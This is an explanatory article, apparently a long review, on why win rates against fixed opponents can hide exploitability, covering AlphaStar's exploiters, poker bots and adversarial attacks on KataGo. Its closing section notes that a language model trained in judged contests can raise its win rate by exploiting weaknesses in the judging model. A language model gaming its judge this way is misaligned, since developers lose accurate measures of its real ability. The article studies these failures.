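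Practice against old versions cannot prepare an agent for a strategy that no old version used. The league's exploiters look for such strategies. Main exploiters train mostly against the current main agents. The system adds a main exploiter to the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. It then resets the exploiter to the network that learned from human games, so the search for weaknesses starts again. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the entire league, and each has a 25% chance of being reset after it joins.

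In the simplified Protoss setting, Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues with and without exploiters:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole groups of agents. Let $P_{ij}$ be the win rate of agent $i$ in league $A$ against agent $j$ in league $B$. Each league chooses a mixture of its agents, $p$ or $q$, and the measure is league $A$'s win rate when both choose as well as possible:

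$$\max_p \min_q \sum_{i,j} p_i\,P_{ij}\,q_j.$$

A score of 50% means the leagues are equally strong. Unlike Elo, the measure lets the opposing league favor the agents that are most effective against the league being evaluated.

Elo and relative population performance can differ widely, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one league contains only players who always show rock, while another has players for all three moves. Against a test set with equal numbers of each move, every player in both leagues averages 50%, so they all have the same Elo. But when the leagues meet, the second can use only its paper players and win every game, so its relative population performance is 100% and the rock league's is 0%.

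The Elo column ranks the three AlphaStar leagues in the same order as the second column, so developers relying on it would still have chosen the right one. But Elo does not show how vulnerable the league of main agents was. That league was trained with the best method in the earlier comparison, which had a rating of 1,540 and little forgetting, yet it won only 6% of games once the opposing side could choose its agents.

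However, relative population performance measures a whole league, while DeepMind used individual main agents in matches against people. Adding agents to a league can never lower its score against a given opposing league, because the new agents don't have to be played. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% may therefore come from the addition of exploiters rather than from more robust main agents. The score also covers only strategies in the opposing league, so it doesn't measure exploitability by every possible opponent.

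Hernandez and colleagues' results show that this limitation matters. They used the same measure to compare checkpoints from plain self-play with those from the other methods, on a scale where zero means equal strength. Although the plain self-play checkpoints kept cycling, all the comparisons ended close to zero, and plain self-play even did better than training against the full history. They suggest that plain self-play quickly produces versions that each favor rock, paper or scissors, and that a mixture of these can reproduce almost any strategy. As with fictitious play, the mixture can be hard to exploit even if each version is easy to exploit.

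The rising Elo ratings are better evidence that exploiters improved the main agents themselves. But 40 of the 57 test opponents came from training with the full league, so main agents trained with both types of exploiter may have had more practice against similar strategies. Separate ratings against the 17 validation agents would have helped rule this out.

### Evidence on the full AlphaStar league

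The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and trained for 44 days. By the end it contained almost 900 players, counting every saved copy. Vinyals and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that the main agents neither cycled nor forgot much.

They calculated the equilibrium mixture of all players in the league at various points in training. The mixture gave most of its weight to recent players. For example, one player entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. As in Nash averaging, old players would have regained weight if the main agents had started losing to them.

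The researchers also counted cycles of three players in which each beats the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of this gap arises because far more groups of three include an exploiter. If a quarter of the 900 players were main agents, they would form about 1.9 million groups of three, and around 0.01% of those would be cycles, compared with about 2.5% of the other 119 million groups. A group of main agents would still be over 200 times less likely to form a cycle. The count leaves out weaker cycles, such as those with win rates of 60%.

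Main exploiters became less successful as training went on. This is stronger evidence of robustness than wins over old checkpoints, because the exploiters trained against the current main agents. The exploiters may have done worse because the main agents had fewer weaknesses, but they may also have had too little time to catch up, since each reset sent them back to the same starting level while the main agents kept improving.

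The main agents also did better over time against the 17 held-out strategies, in matches of 160 games. This addresses Miconi's objection more directly, since the validation agents came from separate training without exploiters. But they were not fully independent, because all of AlphaStar's agents began by imitating human games, and training penalized them for moving too far from human play. Human data was essential to their strength, since in the ablations an agent trained without it had an Elo rating of only 149. But relying on human data means that a strategy humans never use could be missing from the league, the exploiters and the test sets.

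Games against people provided the most independent test. AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where its final version was rated above 99.8% of ranked players with each of the three races. These ratings are good evidence of general skill at a high level. However, the final version played only 30 games with each race, and it used anonymous accounts so that opponents would not know they were playing AlphaStar. The researchers had stopped an earlier test when players identified its accounts.

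Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. An opponent who played it only once could not study its habits, test a counter-strategy and use it again. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to a preliminary version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

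## Poker programs that became easier to exploit as training continued

DeepMind could not compute how much a best response would win against AlphaStar, but researchers at the University of Alberta can compute this exactly for programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. They found that some programs became easier to exploit during training, even as the error that training was meant to reduce kept falling.

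In this game, each player holds two private cards, shares up to five public cards with the opponent, and bets fixed amounts over four rounds. Before researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, they mostly compared programs by playing them against each other, especially in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that the university's later programs beat its earlier ones, but nobody knew until 2011 whether they were also becoming less exploitable.

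All the poker results below are in milli-big-blinds per game, the unit researchers use for both winnings and exploitability. A game is one deal, and a milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A player who always folds loses 750 per game on average, because they lose the whole big blind in one seat and half of it in the other. Professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 per game.

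### Solving a smaller game

Limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and no one solved it until 2015. Before then, developers used abstraction, which means solving a smaller game in which similar hands are merged. For example, a program might sort the hands in each betting round into ten groups by strength. To play real poker, it looks up its hand's group and follows the strategy for that group, so it plays every hand in the group the same way. One such abstraction has 57 million information sets, which are the situations a player can tell apart.

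The usual way to solve the smaller game is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which resembles self-play. It starts with an arbitrary strategy for each player and plays the two against each other. At every decision, it compares what each action would have earned with what the current strategy earned, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. Differences count for more at decisions that the opponent's play and the cards make likely. In the next round, each player chooses actions with positive regret more often, and in the standard version does so in proportion to their regret.

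As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies to the average strategy over all rounds. If neither player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per game by using one fixed strategy throughout, the two averages are within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium. With CFR, $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. But the guarantee holds only for the abstract game that the algorithm solves.

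### The exploitability of competition programs

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues found four ways to speed up the best-response calculation for the full game. The opponent cannot see which of up to 1,326 hands a player holds, so its probability of taking each action is the same for all of them. The calculation can therefore look up these probabilities once and evaluate every hand together, which they estimate made it about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength at the end of each deal avoids comparing every pair and makes the calculation another 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as interchangeable makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts, so the whole calculation, which takes 76 days of processor time, can finish in just over a day on 72 processors.

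The researchers applied it to seven programs from the 2010 competition, with the developers' help. The table compares each program's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition's elimination event:

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
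| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO despite being more than twice as exploitable. PULPO was more exploitable than GS6.IRO but did much better against Rockhopper, and it won the event for total winnings against all competitors. PULPO always takes the same action in a given situation, which makes it more exploitable but helps it against weak opponents. Direct play between PULPO and Hyperborean.IRO was too close to show which was stronger, even though PULPO was almost three times as exploitable.

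A program can still have both low exploitability and good match results. From 2007 to 2010, the University of Alberta's competition programs became consistently less exploitable as their abstractions grew. According to Johanson, the program Slumbot won both main limit events in 2012 and was the least exploitable of the four programs tested, with an exploitability of 91.

Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an adversary could reach a program's full exploitability without knowing its complete strategy in advance. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008 even though the five strategies it switched between had exploitabilities between 227 and 264.

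### Overfitting to the abstract game

The 2011 study also tracked exploitability during training for two abstractions of equal size. In both runs, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game used for training, but in the full game the strategy was meant for, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. The researchers call this a form of overfitting.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports CFR results for two abstractions with 57 million information sets each. One has ten groups of hands per round, and the program keeps a record of which groups its hand belonged to earlier in the deal. The other has 9,000 groups per round, but the program doesn't keep that record. With ten groups, full-game exploitability fell to a low of 277 after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then rose to 305. With 9,000 groups,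 it fell to a low of 241 within the first hour, then rose to 289.

These increases of about 10% and 20% came after a much larger early fall, so training did help overall. But stopping at the lowest point would have produced a better worst case with much less computation, and a developer who watched only the abstract game would have had no reason to stop there.

Testing against a pool of frozen programs built with the same abstraction would not have reliably revealed the rise in exploitability either. If a program's exploitability in the abstract game is $\varepsilon$, no opponent confined to that abstraction can win more than $\varepsilon$ per game from it on average over both seats. As training reduced $\varepsilon$, the program's guaranteed minimum result against every opponent in such a pool improved, even while its guaranteed minimum against unrestricted opponents got worse.

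The 2011 study does not report a win-rate curve for its overfitting runs. The 2012 paper charts the results of CFR programs against a frozen competition program over training, but it gives numbers only for the final programs and does not discuss whether their match results improved while their exploitability rose. The evidence that win rate and exploitability can rise together in poker is therefore indirect.

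Another experiment in Johanson's thesis did use a frozen opponent to track training. The researchers compared two versions of CFR by playing their programs, at various stages of training, against the university's 2010 competition entry in matches of 10 million hands. According to a footnote, they considered using full-game exploitability but found it hard to interpret, because a program can become more exploitable as it approaches equilibrium in the abstract game. Using match results made sense for their purpose, since one-on-one results decided the competition, but without measuring exploitability they couldn't tell whether the programs were becoming more exploitable.

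### Why restricted opponents miss the weakness

An opponent confined to the same abstraction cannot exploit differences between hands in the same group. Suppose a program bets 1 chip into a pot of 2. Calling costs the opponent 1 chip and can win 3, so a call breaks even if it wins 25% of the time. Suppose also that the abstraction groups the opponent's stronger and weaker hands together, and that the two are equally common.

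| Stage of training | Stronger hands win | Weaker hands win | Restricted opponent's gain | Unrestricted opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 35% | 25% | 0.2 chips | 0.2 chips |
| Late | 45% | 5% | 0 | 0.4 chips |

The gains are averages per bet, compared with always folding. Early on, the merged group wins 30% of the time, so both opponents profit by calling with every hand in it. Training then changes which hands the program bets until the group's average win rate is exactly 25%. The restricted opponent can no longer gain by calling, so the program shows no weakness in the abstract game. But an opponent who can tell the hands apart calls with the stronger ones and folds the weaker ones, and now gains twice as much as before. Training corrected the group's average because restricted opponents could exploit it, but nothing in the abstract game stopped the difference between hands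 within the group from growing.

The 2012 paper isolates the effect of restricting the opponent. In a two-round version of hold'em, small enough to solve without abstraction, the researchers kept the program's abstraction fixed and changed only its training opponent. With an abstraction of five groups, the program's exploitability was 144 after training against an opponent with the same abstraction and 81 after training against an opponent with no abstraction. With another abstraction, of 570 groups, the figures were 103 and 25. Both programs in each comparison could represent the same strategies, so the difference came from the opponent.

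This explains why the solution to an abstract game can be a poor strategy in the full game, but not why exploitability should rise late in training. The equilibrium of an abstract game has no special status in the full game, so getting closer to it need not help. In the 2011 study, adding 4% to the winner's payoff during training lowered exploitability in the unmodified game from 267 to 261. The researchers suggest that the change may mask some of the errors caused by abstraction.

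### Training against an unrestricted best response

Johanson and colleagues built a method called CFR-BR to apply this lesson to the full game. The program still uses an abstraction, but its opponent plays a best response without one, so training penalizes any weakness that an unrestricted opponent can exploit. With enough training, the method converges to the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent.

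A direct implementation would have needed a new 76-day calculation in every training iteration. An ordinary CFR opponent without abstraction would have required 140 terabytes of memory. The researchers instead divided the game in two. In the early betting rounds, the opponent learns by CFR without abstraction. For the later rounds, the method samples a set of public cards, computes a best response for that part of the game, uses it for one update and discards it. The opponent then needs only about one gigabyte of memory.

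| Abstraction | Lowest exploitability during CFR | Final exploitability with CFR | Final exploitability with CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per round | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups per round | 241 | 289 | 61 |

Most of the available improvement therefore came from changing the opponent, since stopping CFR at its best point would have recovered only a small part of it. Johanson also compares the two methods in 18 abstractions, where exploitability ranged from 275 to 358 with CFR and from 65 to 106 with CFR-BR. One CFR-BR strategy used only two groups per round and was small enough to fit on a floppy disk. Its exploitability was 218, lower than that of five of the seven programs tested from the 2010 competition.

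In direct matches, however, the CFR-BR programs lost to the final CFR programs, by 24 to 26 with ten groups and by 17 to 19 with 9,000 groups. A developer who kept the winner of each match would have chosen a program over three times as exploitable as the loser with ten groups, and almost five times as exploitable with 9,000.

CFR-BR's failure to win these matches was predictable, because a CFR program close to equilibrium in the abstract game at least breaks even, to within a small error, against every strategy in that abstraction, including the CFR-BR programs. CFR-BR trades some performance against opponents restricted to the abstraction for protection against unrestricted ones.

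The pattern also held against an outside opponent. The researchers matched all four programs against the university's 2011 competition entry, whose abstraction was 100 times larger, which let it distinguish many more hands. All four lost, but in each abstraction the CFR program lost by less. The best CFR program lost by 7.5 and the worst CFR-BR program by 39.9. The competition entry, however, played a fixed strategy that was not designed to exploit them. When the researchers applied CFR-BR to the larger abstraction, exploitability fell from 104 to 41, the lowest known for the game at the time.

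CFR was the better choice for a competition against similar programs, while CFR-BR was better against an opponent with time to study it and work out a counter-strategy.

### Testing no-limit programs

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, so the game is far too large to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs with a simpler adversary called local best response. Local best response needs no training, but it needs the program's probability of taking each action with each possible hand.

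The adversary starts by treating every hand its opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the program's probability of taking that action with it, and rescales the results to add up to one. It then considers its own options as if neither player would bet again. For a bet or raise of $a$ chips, the expected gain is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right],$$

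where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the cost of calling, $f$ is the probability that the program folds, and $w$ is the adversary's chance of winning if it doesn't. The adversary takes the option with the highest expected gain, or folds if no option has a positive one. As with a trained adversary, its average winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs:

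| Program | Adversary's highest winnings |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

Even allowing for chance, each program could be made to lose more than 3,180, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Yet the winning margins in matches between the top three programs of 2016 were all below 24. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although Act1 appeared less exploitable. These tests cover finished programs, so they do not show how exploitability changed during training.

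Merging hands caused most of the weakness. The adversary still won about 2,600 to 4,000 when it could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. The programs' abstractions almost always include those options, so unfamiliar bet sizes cannot explain the losses.

Another program in the study distinguished every hand but had considered only those four options during training. When the adversary used the same options, it lost 536 per game to the program, even though a full best response with those options would have won 90. When the adversary could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. Distinguishing every hand still left the program exposed to opponents who bet outside the four options.

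As in the robot experiments, an adversary can miss a weakness because of its own limits. This one looks only one action ahead and tends to bet too early. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 5,062 when it was limited to checking or calling until the last two rounds.

### Recent programs judged against a frozen opponent

Some poker research in 2026 still relies on frozen opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play and does not adapt to its opponent. GPT-4 lost 1,362 per game, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 160. This is strong evidence that the newer model makes fewer costly mistakes. But Provost and colleagues say the benchmark does not measure exploitability, and they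 think the models are probably highly exploitable.

A poker program can make two kinds of mistake. One is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player. The other is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely, which costs nothing against an equilibrium player but lets an adaptive opponent profit. In the poker tests, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could tell when its hand was strong. If a later model made fewer mistakes of the first kind but became more predictable, its benchmark score would improve while it became easier to exploit.

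*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent to test expert rules that guide a language model's play. With the rules, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57 (standard errors 25 and 21). The rules give each hand a budget for betting, and once it runs out, the model generally has to check. An opponent who had read the published rules might therefore learn something about the model's hand from a check. How much the opponent could gain from this is unknown, because the results cover only play against GTO Wizard AI and do not include exploitability.

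That gap would be easy to fill for some poker games. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent on two very small poker games to recognize weak opponents from their earlier hands and exploit them. They tracked its progress by playing it against scripted opponents, including some held out from training, and against an equilibrium strategy. In the larger game, Leduc hold'em, it won about 1,100 per game from the opponents used in training and 1,160 from the held-out ones, and nearly broke even against the equilibrium strategy. This is good evidence that it learned to exploit unfamiliar scripted opponents.

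Murgoci and colleagues note that exploitability can be computed exactly in both games, but they report only winnings against fixed opponents. Computing it for the full agent would be harder because that agent uses earlier hands, so an adversary could play some hands badly to mislead it and profit later. The researchers also tested a version without access to earlier hands. An ordinary best-response calculation at each checkpoint would show whether that version's exploitability rose along with its winnings.

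## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trained adversary

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers cannot compute how much a best response would win, although they could for limit hold'em. They have to train an adversary and count its wins. In 2022, a team did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How KataGo's networks are rated

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In its current training run, which began in November 2020, volunteers' computers play training games and separate rating games between saved networks. According to KataGo's training site, the run had produced 958 networks and about 2.1 million rating games by late 2026.

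These ratings avoid some faults of a promotion chain. Each network plays a variety of others, which is meant to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, according to the site. Old networks also keep playing new rating games, so later results can correct errors lower on the scale. The ratings may still be mildly inflated, according to the same site, because KataGo's networks play only one another.

In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer David Wu, posting as lightvector, explains that the rating scale starts at random play and that large leads on it are sums of smaller ones. A lead of 1,150 points represents about six smaller leads added together, each equivalent to winning three games out of four, rather than a measured record of 750 wins to one loss.

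According to KataGo's training history, the run that finished in June 2020 ended more than 700 rating points above the June 2019 run, which implies a win rate of at least 98%. In the current run, the top network was rated about 13,227 before self-play switched to a larger network in January 2022. Stronger designs followed in 2023 and 2024.

Part of the rise comes from extra computation. In rating games, both networks get the same number of visits (roughly, the positions a program examines before each move), but a larger network needs more computation per visit. The site estimates that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 points.

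### An adversary trained against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network at the time and trained other networks to beat it. Their method resembles self-play, with two changes. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would make it a better Go player without teaching it to exploit KataGo. And when it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to query the network on any position, but the method did not use the network's weights.

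The adversary started from random play, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest network, they gradually increased the amount of search that network could use.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

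The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary won all 1,048 games against it when KataGo played without search. A developer who tested only against the earlier adversary would have considered the problem solved. The new one, called the cyclic adversary, gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

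The cyclic adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, chance can move the last two figures by 11 or 12 percentage points either way. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

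Even so, the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, but amateurs beat it. No single rating can describe those results, because its score against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 Elo points above that superhuman program, while its losses to amateurs would put it below ordinary club players.

If the adversary joined the 958 networks in KataGo's rating pool and every opponent counted equally, losing to it would lower a network's average win rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

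Wang and colleagues contrast their result with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. They can both be right if the argument applies only to players who are good at Go in general. KataGo's networks may rank consistently among themselves, but an adversary doesn't have to be good at Go to beat them.

### Other Go programs and human players

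Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, especially since its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponents'.

People could use the weakness more effectively. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

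*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the attack, reports that once the ring is in danger, the program often makes unimportant moves elsewhere instead of saving it. Wu theorizes that KataGo learned a way of counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. A group with no liberties left is captured, so a program that miscounts them can evaluate a doomed group as safe.

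More rating games would not have revealed the flaw because it was widespread among the networks. If every network misjudges rings in the same way, none will build one to exploit an opponent's weakness. Self-play had apparently never produced an opponent that did.

### Repairs tested against old and new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. They later added more such positions, including some found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others. For each, they measured how the defended program did against an existing adversary and against one trained specifically to beat it.

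The table adds two earlier repairs from Wang and colleagues. The number of visits in brackets is the defended program's search budget.

| Repair | Old adversary's win rate | Fresh adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% (no search) | 100% (no search) |
| KataGo after five months of cyclic positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo after a year of cyclic positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
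| KataGo after further positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 59% (4,096) |
| Different network design | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The search budgets don't always match. But where the program searched more against the fresh adversary, the comparison probably understates the gap, because adversaries usually win less often when the program searches more.

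The May 2024 row is the clearest comparison. An adversary aimed at KataGo's late 2023 networks beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, its win rate fell to 3% against the May network at the same setting. The May network was still vulnerable to a new adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The old adversary's 3% win rate alone would have made the repair look almost completely successful.

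That new adversary also worked against older KataGo networks, including the December one. At least part of the weakness therefore existed before the repair, and the earlier adversary had found a different part.

Training on an adversary's games covers only a small part of the problem, Wu argues in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project. Rings can differ in size, in the liberties of the surrounding groups, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous, and self-play rarely produces any of them. An adversary that finds one or two that work gains little by finding others, so its games include few of them.

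An adversary trained against the December 2023 network found a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. Wu found that the network made the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the rule was in force. This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the misjudged rings. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game in which a person used the trick to beat the December network at one visit, but notes that the trick requires more precision as the program searches more.

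After KataGo's developers added positions from this attack too, the attack, which had won 91% of its games, won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it.

A later version of a program may beat an old adversary even if nobody has fixed the weakness it exploits. When Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary, an early version worked against an early KataGo checkpoint but did poorly against later ones, although KataGo's developers did not yet know of the attack. An old adversary's win rate can therefore drop simply because the program now plays differently.

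### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each repair may stop only one attack, so Tseng and colleagues repeated the process, alternately training a defender against the latest adversary and an adversary against the latest defender. In each defensive round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve general skill.

After nine rounds, the final defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games when it had enough search. Defenders generally did well against every earlier adversary, and adversaries did well against every earlier defender. These results would nearly fill the triangle in Cliff and Miller's test for co-evolution, and they showed little sign of cycling or forgetting. Each defender's training data still included games from all previous rounds, which probably helped.

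The researchers then trained a ninth adversary against the final defender. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its whole training history used 26% as much computation as the defender's. The smaller amount matters because an attacker with as much computation as the defender could always win 50% of games by training a copy of it.

They also trained two adversaries that had never met the earlier defenders:

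| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Started from an early, non-cyclic checkpoint | 81% | 4% |
| Started from the original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% |

Both still found ring attacks, but these mostly stopped working when the defender searched more, so the nine rounds had given some protection. The ninth adversary did much better at high search, so the researchers would have overestimated that protection if they had stopped after these two tests.

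The same mistake was possible during the nine rounds. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders when the defenders used at least 16 visits, so the defenders looked robust. The ninth adversary beat all three, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had become stuck refining attacks that only partly worked.

It is hard to predict when a stuck adversary will start to improve. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then suddenly found an attack that worked even when its opponent used a lot of search. An adversary that started as a copy of KataGo, and so already played Go very well, made no progress in 50 million training steps. As in the robot experiments, a failed attack may reflect how the adversary trained.

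Finding attacks also took much more compute than learning to defend against them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282. The researchers suggest that this approach might work if varied attacks could be found with less compute, since the defender learned to counter each one quickly. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, as AlphaStar's league did.

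The final defender was weaker at ordinary Go than the original KataGo network, which beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The defensive training may not be the whole cause, because the researchers had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features for simplicity. Still, a developer choosing between the two by direct play would have kept the original, even though it loses 97% of games to the first cyclic adversary.

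### Transformers and the latest KataGo networks

KataGo's networks were convolutional at the time, so they processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might explain why they misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

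The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against that program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. This shows that convolution was not the sole cause of the vulnerability. It doesn't show that the attack takes little compute, because the program had received much less training than KataGo, and training the adversary took over four times as much compute as training the program. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots gives the learner little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

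Later work with transformers has been more encouraging, but only against the old adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on human games. Each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

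This is good evidence that the mixed network evaluates those rings better. It also played better against ordinary KataGo networks, winning 61% of games compared with 54%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and the earlier transformer's results against an existing adversary and a newly trained one were very different, at 2.5% and 78%.

In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformers, which its site describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Its self-play began switching to them in August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. These announcements cover only strength and speed, and the ratings still come from games between KataGo networks. They are good evidence that KataGo has improved at ordinary Go, but not that a newly trained adversary would find the new networks harder to beat.

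### What game theorists already knew

Soon after the first attack appeared, a critic on Twitter objected that naive self-play can produce exploitable strategies and that this was textbook knowledge. Multi-agent systems researchers had studied less exploitable methods for decades, and the critic wanted newcomers to build on that work instead of rediscovering it.

The researchers replied that they understood why specialists would be unsurprised, but that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail. They thought the limits of self-play should become common knowledge because it was still widely used and had produced famous successes.

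KataGo was bound to have weak spots, as the critic says and Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. But theory doesn't predict how large those weak spots are in a particular program, how much computation it takes to find them, or whether a person can use them. A flaw that took more computation to find than KataGo's whole training, or that disappeared with a little search, would have fit the theory equally well. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile found large weaknesses in a second program when they trained an adversary that won 90% of its Go games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits.

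### When a rare losing line matters

Another objection is that KataGo is still extraordinarily strong, and that one odd way of losing is weak evidence about its ordinary strength. Cyclic groups are rare in normal games. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo for years to practise and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

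For those uses the objection is largely right. If the losing line came up by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone choosing a network to review normal games should care more about its rating than about the cyclic adversary, and might reasonably reject the nine-round defender for being weaker. However, KataGo's analysis may be badly wrong when a game does contain a ring.

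An opponent who knows how to build the ring can do so deliberately, so its frequency in ordinary games is irrelevant. The expert who gave a KataGo bot nine stones was far weaker than the bot by any normal measure, and a player with the same knowledge could use it in every game on a public server. The worst case matters more than the average for a bot that plays for prizes or rankings, or for a claim that a program can beat any human.

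## Win rates against fixed opponents in language-model training

Researchers also train language models in games, debates and other contests, and often track progress by the win rate against a frozen model. The rules determine the winner in Go or poker, but the judge of a debate or a comparison of two written answers is usually another language model. In these judged contests, a win rate can rise because the learner has found weaknesses in the judge, the opponent or both.

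### Games against a frozen language model

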